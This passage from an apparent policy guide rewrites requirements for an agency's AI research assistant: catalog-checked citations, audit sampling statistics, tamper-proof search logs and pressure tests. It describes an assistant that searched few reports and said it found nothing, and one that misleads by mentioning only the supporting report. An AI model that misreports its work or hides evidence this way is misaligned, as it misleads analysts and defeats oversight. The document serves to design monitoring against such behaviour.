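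- **B1.** The assistant shall cite reports by catalog number. A separate program shall insert the titles and withhold any answer with a number that isn't in the catalog.
- **B2.** Of the answers that pass this program, fewer than 1 in 1,000 shall refer to a nonexistent report. Testers shall show this at 95 percent confidence, using randomly chosen real questions.
- **B3.** In service, clerks shall check 300 randomly chosen answers a day, and analysts shall report any false citation they find. If the clerks find two or more in a ten-day batch, the agency shall withdraw the assistant until it has found and fixed the cause.

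Testers can check the number lookup in B1 completely. If catalog numbers have six digits, a computer can try all one million of them. With 2,000 reports in the library, the program should accept 2,000 numbers and reject the other 998,000. This result doesn't depend on the language model, so it remains valid when the vendor replaces the model, but the agency should repeat the test when the program or the catalog changes. The agency should also count each withheld answer as a failure under requirement A, so that the builder can't use a strict checker to hide a poor model.

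B2 covers citations in ordinary prose, which bypass the program. Clerks need about 150 hours to check the necessary 2,995 answers at three minutes each. To measure how many false citations the clerks catch, testers can mix in 100 planted ones. If the clerks catch 90, the test excludes only violation rates above about 1 in 900, even before allowing for uncertainty in that 90 percent.

The official should know that at 100,000 queries a day, up to about 110 false citations could still reach analysts daily. Reducing that to 11 would take about 1,500 hours of checking.

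Each ten-day batch in B3 contains 3,000 answers. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the clerks miss nothing, a batch has about a 4 percent chance of triggering a withdrawal, or a little more than one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a withdrawal rises to 80 percent per batch. By then, analysts would have received about 1,000 false citations, so their reports matter as an earlier warning.

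### Requirement C, rewritten

Requirement C, the ban on misleading the analyst, needs more drastic changes:

- **C1.** Software that the assistant can't alter shall record every search it runs, every report it opens and every error it receives.
- **C2.** A program shall add to each answer the number of reports searched, taken from this log. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers shall contain a statement about the search that contradicts the log.
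- **C3.** Testers shall put each new version under pressure to give a false account, and shall report the limits of their tests along with the results.
- **C4.** The agency has not verified that the assistant never misleads analysts in ways the log can't reveal. A named official accepts this for a stated use and period.

C1 and C2 fix the problem in the original example, where the assistant searched very few reports and said it found nothing. The analyst would now see "40 of 2,000 reports searched" below the answer and could ask for a wider search.

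Comparing the assistant's own account with the log is harder, because the account is in ordinary language. A second language model could make the comparison, but the agency would have to test that model too. Testers could alter 299 accurate accounts so that each contradicts its log. If the second model catches all 299, its miss rate on contradictions of that kind is probably below 1 percent.

For C3, testers could break the search tool halfway through a task, set an impossible deadline, or mention that a supervisor wants a particular answer. Their report should state which version they tested, how many times, what kinds of pressure they left out, and how often the assistant's reasoning mentioned a test. It should also give the share of planted violations they caught, because without an estimate of d the official can't tell how much evidence a clean result provides.

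C4 is needed because an assistant can mislead people even when its log is complete and it says nothing false. Suppose it opens two reports that disagree and mentions only the one that supports the analyst's theory. The log lists both reports, but it doesn't show that the analyst needed to hear about the other one.

| What the original required | What the new package provides | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
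| B: never cite a false catalog number | A checker that testers have tried on every number | Nothing, as long as the checker and catalog work as tested |
| B: never refer to a false report in prose | A rate below about 1 in 900, with daily audits | Any guarantee about a single answer |
| C: never give a false account of the search | Comparison with the log | Contradictions that the comparison misses |
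| C: never hide how little it searched | The number of reports in every answer | Omissions about anything else |
| C: never mislead by selection or emphasis | Pressure tests, limited use and a signature | Verification |

On this evidence, the official could reasonably accept the assistant for background research for six months, or until the vendor changes the model. Analysts would open each cited report before using it, and most mistakes would waste time or cause analysts to miss a lead. The official should refuse to let it help choose targets, because the last row of the table would then depend on little more than a signature, and an error could kill people before the next audit.
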